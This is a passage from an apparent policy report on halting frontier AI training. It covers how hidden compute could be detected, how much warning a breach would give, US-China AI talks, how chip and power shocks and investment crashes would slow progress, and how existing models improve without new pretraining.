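### The size of the run that inspectors must catch

Fithian's main reply to sceptics is that a frontier run is too big to hide. He estimates that GPT-6 Astra's run on more than 100,000 chips took four to six months. The Mint article argues that a significant advance on it would require hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and that the cheater would have to convince the world the whole time that the chips were serving customers. According to Fithian, all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. Chips also leave a long paper trail, because a business that hides them from the tax authorities loses large deductions.

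Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the rest, but that would still leave around a million unaccounted for. Those would be enough for ten runs like Astra's, though they are presumably scattered among many owners.

Smaller hidden data centres are also much harder to find. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. One analysis of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000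 H100s, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

The argument from scale therefore works well today but gets weaker as methods improve. Suppose Astra took 100,000 chips for five months, or 500,000 chip-months. A government with 30,000 hidden chips would need 17 months to repeat the run, but only five if methods improved 3.5-fold. Scher and colleagues' limit has the same weakness. At 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, Astra's run would have used about 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. If methods improved 3.5-fold a year, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP would match it in a little over five years.

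Methods might not improve that fast during a halt. The table uses the earlier research equation, with b between 0.5 and 1, to estimate how long it would be until 10,000 chips could do what now takes 100,000. It counts Astra's chips as H100s, although they were almost certainly faster.

| Research during the halt | Years until 10,000 chips can do the work of 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Methods improve 3.5-fold a year | About 2 |
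| Experimental compute stays constant | 3.5 to 7 |
| Experimental compute falls to a tenth | 31 to 64 |

A ten-year halt seems realistic only if experiments shrink along with training. Scher and colleagues would try to restrict a narrow range of research by law, as countries already do for nuclear and chemical weapons. The hardwired pause would have a similar effect without policing what researchers think about, because phasing out chips that can train models also removes the chips needed for experiments. In the years before the phase-out, though, it would depend on the same unproven checks as the other proposals.

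Two considerations make a halt look somewhat more workable. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the biggest improvements help mainly in large runs, a small hidden project would gain less from new methods than is assumed in the table. And a cheater that only matched Astra would not be ahead, because the other side would have Astra too. On the other hand, Chinese companies have had years of practice working with fewer advanced chips. Kyle Chan, an expert on Chinese technology, wrote in testimony to Congress that the shortage had forced them to look for more efficient algorithms.

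A limit on measured capability would not need to fall every time methods improved. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Companies would agree not to cross them until researchers had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he did not say where the first limit should be. Perplexity alone would be a poor measure because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at practical tasks without improving its predictions of text. Inspectors could test only the models they knew about, so they would still have to look for hidden chips.

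### How much warning a breach would give

A halt can survive some cheating if the other side has time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how this time shrinks during a pause. In the model, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level if it secretly resumed development at full speed. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, with compute doubling every six months, so two years into the pause the same secret effort would take only 5.7 months.

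With less warning time, each country has to spend more on monitoring to deter the other. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to them once the warning time drops below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. If monitoring costs half as much, the pause can last 31.8 months, and if it costs twice as much, the pause isn't worth starting. Joint safety research that both sides can verify extends the pause from 18.9 months to 25.5. Plan A's main pause is meant to last 60 months.

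Gan assumed the values that each country places on a pause, so month 18.9 is not a reliable date for planning. The mechanism is convincing, however, and is a reason to prefer designs that stop the supply of training-capable chips as well as their use. The hardwired pause does this from the start. Countries with similar amounts of compute would have more trouble with a pause, because in Gan's model a follower that matches the leader's compute catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

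### How suddenly a halt could begin

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) distinguishes emergency shutdowns from measures that governments prepare in advance, and the two would take very different amounts of time.

In an emergency, governments could order the owners of large data centres to cut the power. An operator can shut down a whole site this way from a single point. OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that companies can stop their own runs or services within hours or days. If both governments gave the order and the companies obeyed, most known frontier training could probably stop within a week. A data centre with no power is also the easiest to check, since it gives off almost no heat and inspectors don't need to work out what its chips are doing.

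But such a shutdown would also cut off businesses, hospitals and government offices that use AI services. They would soon demand those services back, so a complete shutdown would probably not last more than a few weeks. Governments could leave inference running and ban only training, but each would then have to rely largely on inspectors and the other's records until better checks existed.

A prepared agreement would take years to reach. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) gives one to two years for developing the verification technology, and governments would then have to install it across nearly all of the world's AI compute. The talks that led to the 1987 missile treaty began in 1981. Inference-only chips would add delay, since manufacturers would have to design them for large models and make millions. Even with strong support from both governments, three years from the first serious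 talks to a halt that each could verify would be quick. Once the registers, inspectors and devices were in place, the stop itself could still be sudden, with companies ending their runs on the day the agreement took effect.

Governments could register chips, fund prototypes and place inspectors at a few sites before they agree on any limit. This would shorten the delay if an accident suddenly made a halt popular. Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part, but that it could change within months if AI-enabled attacks crippled important infrastructure.

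### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China are talking about AI, but neither has publicly proposed a halt. At a summit in Washington in late September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed both. Its spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway" and said the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI, as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports.

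The incident channel falls far short of inspections. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect it to cover events such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Both governments would have to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the results of the September summit may be close to the most that the current US-China relationship allows.

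In a November speech, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US and China had set up a dialogue on AI and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Russian state news agency Sputnik quotes the speech in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Such exchanges could eventually help verify a halt, because inspectors from both countries would need common tests.

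Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Trump told the assembled Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI* reports that Trump said the next day they had agreed to create some joint safety mechanisms, but he gave no details. Bessent said they had also agreed that a human must be involved in launching any major military operation. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying this would not affect competition between the two countries.

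That competition could make a future halt harder to enforce. On 16 November, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own supply chain, although he thought it was many years behind. Fithian thinks China still depends on foreign components. If China eventually makes its own advanced chips, a few foreign suppliers will no longer be able to limit its production, and the United States will have to persuade Beijing to let inspectors into Chinese factories.

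## Shocks to chips, electricity and investment

A war, a power shortage or a market crash could slow AI training without anyone deciding to slow it. Most of these shocks would stop new chips from arriving but leave the installed ones running. Their effect therefore depends on how much compute data centres already have (the stock) compared with how much they add each month (the flow).

### How long the installed chips would last

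Suppose the stock grows by a factor G each year. If it is S today, it was S/G a year ago, so the share of today's compute that is less than a year old is 1 − 1/G. (This ignores retired chips, which are few in such a young stock.)

Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the latest annual growth in compute at a factor of 2.6, which means that 62% of the world's AI compute is less than a year old and half is less than nine months old. The average since 2022 is higher, at a factor of 3.3 a year according to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, which would make the share less than a year old 70%. Epoch AI finds that growth in quarterly additions has also slowed, from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

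If the supply of new chips stopped today, AI progress would slow severely but not stop, because companies would keep every chip they have and could go on training models. After one year the world would have 38% of the compute that the trend would have supplied, and after two years 15%. As in the earlier worked example, better methods would still improve frontier models at about a third of today's pace in the first year.

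Chips also break. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that when it trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips interrupted the run 148 times in 54 days and faulty chip memory another 72 times. If each fault had permanently disabled a chip, about 9% of the chips would be lost per year. That is likely an overestimate for young chips, because many can probably be reset or repaired. Even at 9%, with no replacements, 91% of the stock would still work after one year and 75% after three.

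A laboratory short of chips could move some from serving customers to training. If it now splits its compute evenly between serving and research, moving half of the serving chips would give it 50% more compute for research, equal to about five months of growth at the current rate. But it would lose revenue. A very large training run also needs connections among tens of thousands of chips, according to Stratechery, and a site built for serving customers may lack them. Reinforcement learning would be easier to move to such a site, since so much of it is inference.

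A leading laboratory could also outbid other users for computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that most AI compute is outside the leading laboratories, and estimates that OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year. If OpenAI doubled its share of a fixed stock, it would gain as much as it usually does in six months, but its rivals would be bidding for the same chips.

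### From the chip factory to the laboratory

An advanced chip takes about three months to make and several more weeks to package, which means joining the processor to its memory. Then someone has to build it into a server, ship it and install it. A supply cut early in this process therefore takes months to affect a laboratory. The delays in the table are rough estimates based on these production times.

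| What stops | When laboratories would run short | What would limit recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at working data centres | Within minutes | Repair of the grid or an end to rationing |
| Shipments from Taiwan | Three to six months | New factories elsewhere, which take years |
| High-bandwidth memory | Four to eight months | Converting or building memory factories |
| Grid connections for new sites | One to three years | New approvals, or private power plants |
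| New lithography machines | Two years or more | ASML's output and that of its suppliers |

Lithography is the tightest bottleneck in the chip supply chain, but a halt in new machines would take the longest to affect output. According to *AI breakout time*, ASML makes only about 60 of its most advanced machines a year and depends on the German company Zeiss for optics. Mint reports that shipping the equipment takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. If deliveries stopped, chipmakers could still use the machines they have, and only their expansion would be affected. A halt to maintenance and spare parts would reduce output much sooner. In 2024, Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable the machines in Taiwan remotely if China invaded.

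A blockade of Taiwan would be much faster. The island imports nearly all of its energy and can store little natural gas, which generates close to half of its electricity. In *Lights Out?* (2025), the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ran 26 war games of a Chinese blockade and estimated the gas would last about ten days without new deliveries. Chip factories would then compete with homes and hospitals for the remaining electricity, and an unplanned power cut can ruin the wafers in production. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a blockade would cost the world about 5% of its output in the first year, and a war about 10%.

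Laboratories would still receive the chips that had already left Taiwan. With three to six months of deliveries on the way, their compute would grow by 27% to 61% before it stopped growing. Most existing AI compute is also far from any fighting, since 72% of what has been sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. TSMC makes some advanced chips in Arizona, but it has relied on Taiwan to package many of them. A long blockade is the most likely way for the world's supply of AI compute to stop growing for several years. Investors facing a worldwide recession might not pay to replace the factories quickly.

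Shortages of memory and packaging are less dramatic, but companies already face them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies these two, rather than processors, as the bottlenecks in 2025. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of the hardware demands of AI video, cites an estimate that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory that year but only 12% of its advanced processor output.

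This makes a cut in memory much harder to offset than an equal cut in processors. If half of the world's advanced processor output disappeared, those four companies could in principle still get what they used in 2025 by buying 24% of the rest, leaving fewer for phones and laptops. If half of the high-bandwidth memory disappeared, they would lose at least 44% of their supply, because hardly anyone else has any to sell. The study projects that the AI companies' share of advanced processors will rise considerably as they move to the newest manufacturing process, which would leave a smaller share for them to buy from others.

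The current memory shortage is slowing growth rather than stopping it. In October 2025 SK Hynix, the largest maker of high-bandwidth memory, said it had already sold everything it would make in 2026. Memory companies can convert ordinary production lines to make high-bandwidth memory, but Micron has said it takes up about three times as much factory capacity for the same amount of storage. AI buyers therefore push up the price of memory for everyone else. Epoch AI sees some signs that additions of compute have slowed further, but these signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

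### Electricity and sabotage

Texas paused grid approvals for data centres in August 2026. Such a pause doesn't affect sites that are already connected, but it delays those that would have opened a year or more later. Developers can build in another state or generate their own electricity with gas turbines, as Elon Musk's xAI did in Memphis, though both take time and money. If many states followed Texas, companies could end up with chips they had nowhere to plug in. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that his company already had this problem.

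Rationing electricity at operating data centres would be the quickest physical way to slow AI progress. A 2025 Texas law lets the grid operator cut off large new data centres in an emergency. But AI companies save copies of a model throughout training, so a run that loses power for a day loses little more than that day's work. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that AI compute draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to the state of New York. That load is spread over many grids, and no plausible blackout would cover them all.

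In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states will threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, starting with cyberattacks that degrade training runs and going as far as physical attacks on data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. They also suggest building data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

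Sabotage differs from the other shocks because it can destroy part of the existing stock of AI compute. If an attacker destroyed a campus that held 2.5% of the world's total, the industry would add that much again in about nine days at the current rate. The owner would be set back much longer, since few sites can handle the largest training runs and a replacement would take months to assemble, but its rivals would carry on. To stop progress at the frontier, an attacker would have to hit every leading developer repeatedly, at a growing risk of war. The threat of attacks might slow progress more than the attacks themselves if it persuaded governments to negotiate limits.

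### Export controls as an experiment

US restrictions on chip sales to China are the closest thing to an experiment in limiting developers' compute. In October 2022 the US government banned exports of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections between chips but otherwise similar performance. The government banned these a year later, and Nvidia then offered the H20, which had about 15% of an H100's computing power.

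Epoch AI's estimates show how much the second ban cut sales of the chips that Nvidia designed for China. The table totals these estimates, weighting each chip by its computing power relative to an H100.

| Quarter | Nvidia's chips for China, in H100 equivalents | H100s and H200s sold |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2023 | 66,000 | 260,000 |
| Q4 2023 | 23,000 | 422,000 |
| Q1 2024 | 21,000 | 551,000 |
| Q2 2024 | 33,000 | 649,000 |
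| Q3 2024 | 41,000 | 791,000 |
| Q4 2024 | 49,000 | 681,000 |

Within two quarters, the compute that China could legally buy from Nvidia fell by about two-thirds, while sales of the unrestricted chips more than doubled. But Chinese developers kept the chips they had already bought. More than a year after the ban, DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model on which it built R1. The chips were getting old by then, but they were still enough to train a model near the frontier.

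The figures also understate how useful the H20 was. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argues that the controls focused on training and left China with good hardware for inference. Inference often depends more on how quickly a chip can read its memory than on how quickly it calculates, and the H20 has very fast memory. This gap in the controls became more important as RL grew, because good inference chips can also generate the attempts that RL needs.

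China also gets chips from Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei shipped 225,000 AI chips in the first half of 2024, with the computing power of about 90,000 H100s, which is more than Nvidia's H20s supplied in those months. It warns against taking its Huawei figures too literally. Some of Huawei's chips contained processors made by TSMC, which was not supposed to supply Huawei. The research firm TechInsights found one when it took apart a Huawei chip in 2024.

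Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* mentions reports that Chinese companies also obtain controlled chips illicitly. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes this gap as consistent with smuggling. At $25,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 128,000 H100s. The true number would be lower because servers contain other parts and smugglers charge a premium. Still, this route alone could have brought in nearly as much compute over two years as all the H20s that Nvidia sold in 2024, which were equivalent to 144,000 H100s.

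Even with these leaks, China has ended up with only about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022, including the chips it makes itself. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre.

The controls and the greater spending of US companies have given the United States about seven times China's compute, but the gap in capability is smaller than that ratio would suggest. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of how the ECI rises with compute, a developer with equally good methods and a seventh of the compute would score about 13 points lower, which is 11 months of progress. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. In cyber capabilities, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, is six to seven months behind the best closed models. This comparison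 is crude, since national totals don't show how much compute a single laboratory can use, but one would expect distillation and published research to shorten the lag.

Nobody knows how well Chinese developers would have done without the controls. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money, which suggests that it would have trained larger models without the embargo. Chinese progress did not obviously slow after either ban, although old chips, legal substitutes and smuggling would have made a slowdown harder to see. The controls probably delayed Chinese developers by months rather than years. That delay is weak evidence about a worldwide chip shock, in which nobody could learn from a better-supplied rival.

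### When the money runs out

AI companies can keep buying new chips only while they have the money to do so. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology firms made $380 billion in capital investments in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 were roughly double. Wachter and Wachter argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to use savings, borrow or sell shares to keep expanding, and the growth of compute would depend partly on their lenders.

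The laboratories have made large commitments too. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate that Anthropic signed compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was over $11.5 billion. At that rate the agreements equal about 11 years of revenue, though they stretch over many years and revenue is growing fast. Anthropic reportedly made a profit in that quarter and the one before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). OpenAI looked more exposed in September 2025, when The Information reported that it expected to burn about $115 billion in cash by 2029. If its losses are still on that scale, it can't keep expanding without new investors.

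Economists disagree about whether AI investment is a bubble. IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options* covers a November discussion between Jared Bernstein, Jason Furman and Paul Krugman. Bernstein thinks it probably is a bubble. He puts planned spending through 2030 at about $6 trillion and industry revenue at just under $300 billion, and estimates that revenue would have to be $2 trillion to $3 trillion to justify the spending. Furman is more cautious about calling it a bubble, and recalls that he called Tesla one in 2017.

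Asad Ramzanali, who wrote the report "After the AI Crash", makes a similar argument. *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes him in April comparing $5 trillion of investment with revenue in the tens of billions. Bernstein's revenue figure from seven months later is several times as high. The two figures may measure different things, but if even part of the difference is real growth, Ramzanali's case is weaker than it was. He said he could be wrong about how quickly businesses adopt AI.

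In a crash, companies would cancel orders before they switched off any chips. If purchases of compute stayed flat, the stock would still almost double in the next year and grow by another half in the year after. If purchases suddenly halved, the stock would still grow by about half in the first year. Only an extreme crash would stop it from growing altogether. Under Whitfill and colleagues' formula, growth in the time horizon would eventually slow in proportion to growth in compute.

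The installed chips would also remain if a laboratory failed. The five largest cloud companies owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its chips on long contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. If it could no longer pay, the owners would look for other customers. An H100 costs about $25,000 to buy, but its electricity costs only about $1,000 a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, even if the chip and its cooling together draw 1.4 kilowatts. Owners would therefore rather rent chips out at a heavy loss on the purchase price than leave them idle.

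If funding fell, AI labs that depend on investors would probably cut training first, because existing models earn money while a new one earns nothing until its release. Google and others with profitable businesses could then train cheaply on the chips their rivals gave up. A loss of funding would therefore slow frontier AI development as a whole less than it slowed the weakest companies.

### What the telecom crash left behind

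Something similar happened to telecommunications companies after 2000. They had borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre because they expected internet traffic to grow much faster than it did. When investors lost confidence, share prices collapsed, and WorldCom, Global Crossing and many smaller companies went bankrupt. By common estimates, less than 5% of the fibre in the United States was carrying traffic at the time. New owners bought networks for a small fraction of what the networks had cost to build. A Singaporean company paid $250 million for 61.5% of Global Crossing, which had spent billions on its cables. Internet traffic kept growing through the crash, and the cheap capacity later helped make online video affordable.

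AI chips would also become cheap after a crash, but not for as long. Fibre lasts for decades, and its owners can raise its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end. A chip loses most of its value within several years as better ones appear, unless the crash delays those too. Data-centre buildings, grid connections and power plants hold their value longer, more like fibre. Less capacity is idle this time, because customers and researchers are already using most AI chips, whereas most of the fibre had never carried traffic. A fall in AI investment would still leave buyers with cheap compute, and unless a law forbade it, some of them would use it to train new models.

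### What a freeze would do to investment

A freeze chosen for safety reasons could itself cause a crash. *Who Can Say No?* argues that investors have bet on speed and will not let companies slow down. A small test of investors' reactions came on 14 September 2026, the first trading day after Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. Nvidia's shares fell by 3%, AMD's by 4%, Intel's by 6% and SoftBank's by 11%, according to the Los Angeles Times.

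These falls are weak evidence of what a real freeze would do. If investors thought a freeze would halve Nvidia's value, a 3% fall would mean only that they thought a freeze had become six percentage points more likely. Part of SoftBank's fall may have been unrelated to a pause, because SoftBank owns a large stake in OpenAI, which had just said it would not go public this year. Joel Brookhart, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, expected no material slowdown in growth, because companies could keep selling access to current models during a pause.

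He may be right about the laboratories' revenue, but chipmakers are in a different position because stopping training and experiments frees the chips that did this work to serve customers. Nobody needs to buy new chips until demand has caught up. How long that takes depends on what share of chips the freeze releases and how fast customers' demand for compute grows.

| Share of chips released | Wait if demand grows 2.6-fold a year | Wait if demand grows 1.5-fold a year |
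|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 months | 7 months |
| 50% | 9 months | 21 months |

A share of 50% may be realistic for a single laboratory, but the worldwide share is probably closer to 20%, since most AI compute is outside the leading laboratories. Even so, orders for new chips could fall to almost nothing for several months. Some companies would keep buying to replace old hardware or because they expected the freeze to end. Others would cancel more orders than they needed to because lenders had panicked.

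Furman estimates that about 75% of US data-centre investment goes on imports, so Krugman expects that a fall in spending would mostly hit Taiwan and Korea. Furman also estimates that the boom adds 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points to US growth, which the economy could probably lose without a recession.

Share prices are the bigger danger for Americans. Bivens, in *AI briefing*, says hopes for AI raise share prices, which leads shareholders to spend more. A common rule of thumb is that people cut their annual spending by about three cents for every dollar of stock-market wealth they lose. If a freeze wiped out $10 trillion of that wealth, spending would fall by about $300 billion a year, or 1% of US output. Furman observes that stock-market crashes alone rarely cause recessions. But Bernstein worries that hidden borrowing, and deals in which AI companies finance their own customers, could make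 a crash worse. If a recession followed, Furman fears that companies would not rehire the workers they had replaced with AI.

A freeze might also raise some companies' profits, because the owner of the best model would keep its lead without having to pay for a successor. David Bellamy, who works on open-source models at a research institute in the United Arab Emirates, estimates that its model is about six months behind the leaders. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), he said that whoever had the strongest model would dominate the market in an industry-wide freeze. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, thinks smaller companies might have to sell themselves or close. Investors could therefore lose money on chipmakers and start-ups while gaining on one or two laboratories, although those gains would shrink if rivals were still allowed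 to catch up.

Nautilus reports that proponents of inference-only chips argue a halt would not crash the US economy. Fithian, Holliday and Eichengreen explain in Mint that countries would keep the economic benefits of existing models, and chipmakers could sell inference-only chips instead. Bayesian Investor's *Financial costs of an AI pause* (2026) is also fairly optimistic, predicting interest rates of about 7% in 2029 with a pause and 11% without any AI regulation. High rates partly reflect expected growth, so on this forecast a pause would reduce growth considerably but still leave plenty, much of it from robots that need little further progress in general intelligence. This is one investor's judgment, and the no-regulation figure is a guess at what markets would expect in 2028.

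The claim is convincing about the use of AI but less so about the money already invested. Large numbers of inference-only chips for frontier models don't exist yet, so a sudden ban on training-capable chips would stop Nvidia's main business before the replacement was ready. Share prices also reflect hopes for future models, and Bernstein's $2 trillion to $3 trillion of revenue would be much harder to reach with today's models. A freeze announced two years ahead would let companies reduce their orders and redesign their chips, but they might also race to train as much as possible before the deadline. An overnight freeze would probably crash the stock market and quite possibly cause a recession, even though every AI service people now pay for would still be running.

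## How far existing models can improve without new pretraining

Existing AI services would keep improving for a while during a freeze. Developers, and often their customers, can get more out of the same weights by giving a model more time, better tools or several attempts. If the rules allow some training, developers can also adjust the weights without repeating pretraining.

| Route | What changes | Main cost | Legal under a ban on all training? |
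|---|---|---|---|
| More inference per question | The model reasons for longer before it answers | More chip time per answer | Yes |
| Many attempts with selection | The model tries repeatedly, and a test or a vote picks the answer | Rises with the number of attempts | Yes, unless the checker is a model that needs training |
| Tools and memory | The scaffolding | Mostly engineers' time | Yes |
| Teams of agents | Several copies share the work | Often many times that of one agent | Yes |
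| Fine-tuning | The weights, using examples of good work | Usually under 1% of the original training compute | No |
| Further RL | The weights, using rewarded attempts | Weeks or months on many chips | No |

A cap on larger pretraining runs would allow all six methods. A halt in chip supply would too, but heavier inference would then compete with other uses for the same chips. A ban on capability research would let people use existing methods, but a company that designed a better harness might be breaking the law. A ban on using existing models would make all six methods pointless.

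### What each route involves

The simplest way to improve an existing model without new pretraining is to have it reason for longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025, had an option for this, and Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* reports that turning it on made the model write 10 to 20 times as much text. Most frontier models now reason at length by default, so they would gain less from longer reasoning after a freeze that began today than models would have after one that began in 2024.

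Repeated attempts help when a model sometimes succeeds and something can recognise the success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

A model with a one-in-three chance of solving a problem has a 70% chance of solving it at least once in three attempts, but a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance is still below 10% after a hundred. Software tests or a proof checker can pick out the right attempt with almost no compute. When neither is available, a developer can take the most common answer or train a second model to judge the attempts.

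Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, measured how much tools and memory add to a model's performance. They started with a harness that offers only a command line and added components one at a time. On ProgramBench, which asks a model to write a whole program from scratch, tools for finding and editing files raised the score of the Chinese model Qwen3.7-Max by 4.6 points, from 42.9. A component that compressed old context more than halved the text the model had to read, but it lowered the score by 4.9 points, probably because the model lost requirements it needed later.

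They also tried teams of agents. Helper agents with jobs designed for this task, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's, added 5.9 points, while helpers with generic software roles made the result worse. Teams can be expensive. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes one agent that spent 20 minutes and $9 on a computer game that didn't work. A team with the same model and prompt took six hours and $200 to produce a working one.

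Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimate that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. They cite an estimate of about $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4, and 0.01% of that is $5,000. A regulator would struggle to detect training runs that small.

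*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model on records of a harness at work did not move all of the harness's benefits into the weights. The harness did significantly better than a trained model of the same size. The paper also proves, assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, that a harness that calls a model many times can solve problems that no single pass through a model of fixed depth can. The gap closes only if the model gets bigger, the task gets easier or the model reasons for longer.

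Further RL is the most powerful of the six. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, probably started from GPT-4o and needed less than 20% more training compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. But expanding RL took little compute when it was a small part of training, and the next tenfold increase takes much more once RL rivals pretraining in size. In 2025 Epoch AI expected that GPT-6 would not repeat GPT-5's reduction in training compute, and OpenAI did train GPT-6 Astra in its largest run to date.

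### Gains measured in training compute

Giving a model a calculator and running it as part of a team of agents are hard to compare because they help with different tasks. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with compute C gets a certain score on a test with a technique, and a model without it would need training compute C′ to get the same score. The gain is C′/C, so a gain of 5 means the technique raises the score on that test as much as training with five times the compute would.

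"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" (2023) takes its figures from other papers and includes no new experiments, so it can often give only a lower bound on the gain from a technique. It measures that gain as the multiple of training compute that would improve performance by the same amount. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 had about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests was more than 20.

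| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| An agent that learns from its mistakes (LATS) | Over 10 on a coding test | None | 80 times |
| A verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200 times |
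| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions; none on many language tests | 0.3% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain of more than 5. A fivefold gain on every task would be worth about 10 ECI points, or nine months of progress at the recent pace, by Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of how the ECI rises with compute. But such gains can be narrow, as the InstructGPT figures show. The survey also compared its techniques with models that didn't even reason step by step. Developers have since built most of these methods into their products, so they can't provide the same gain again during a freeze.

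In 2025 Epoch AI used the same unit to measure reasoning models. On three maths and science tests, the gain was equivalent to using about ten times as much compute, although individual estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times. For Claude, RL training and longer thinking contributed about equally, so each was worth roughly a threefold increase in compute, or seven ECI points. A ban on all training would allow longer thinking but not RL training.

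Recent studies seem to disagree about how much harnesses matter. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that the spread in scores between models was 5.2 times the spread between harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) found that six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a standard harness, while changing the harness moved a single model's score by more than that. Both can be right, because Harbor-Index included small models such as GPT-5 nano, which no harness can turn into a frontier model. During a freeze, nobody could train better weights, so harness quality would matter more in deciding which leading company had the best product.

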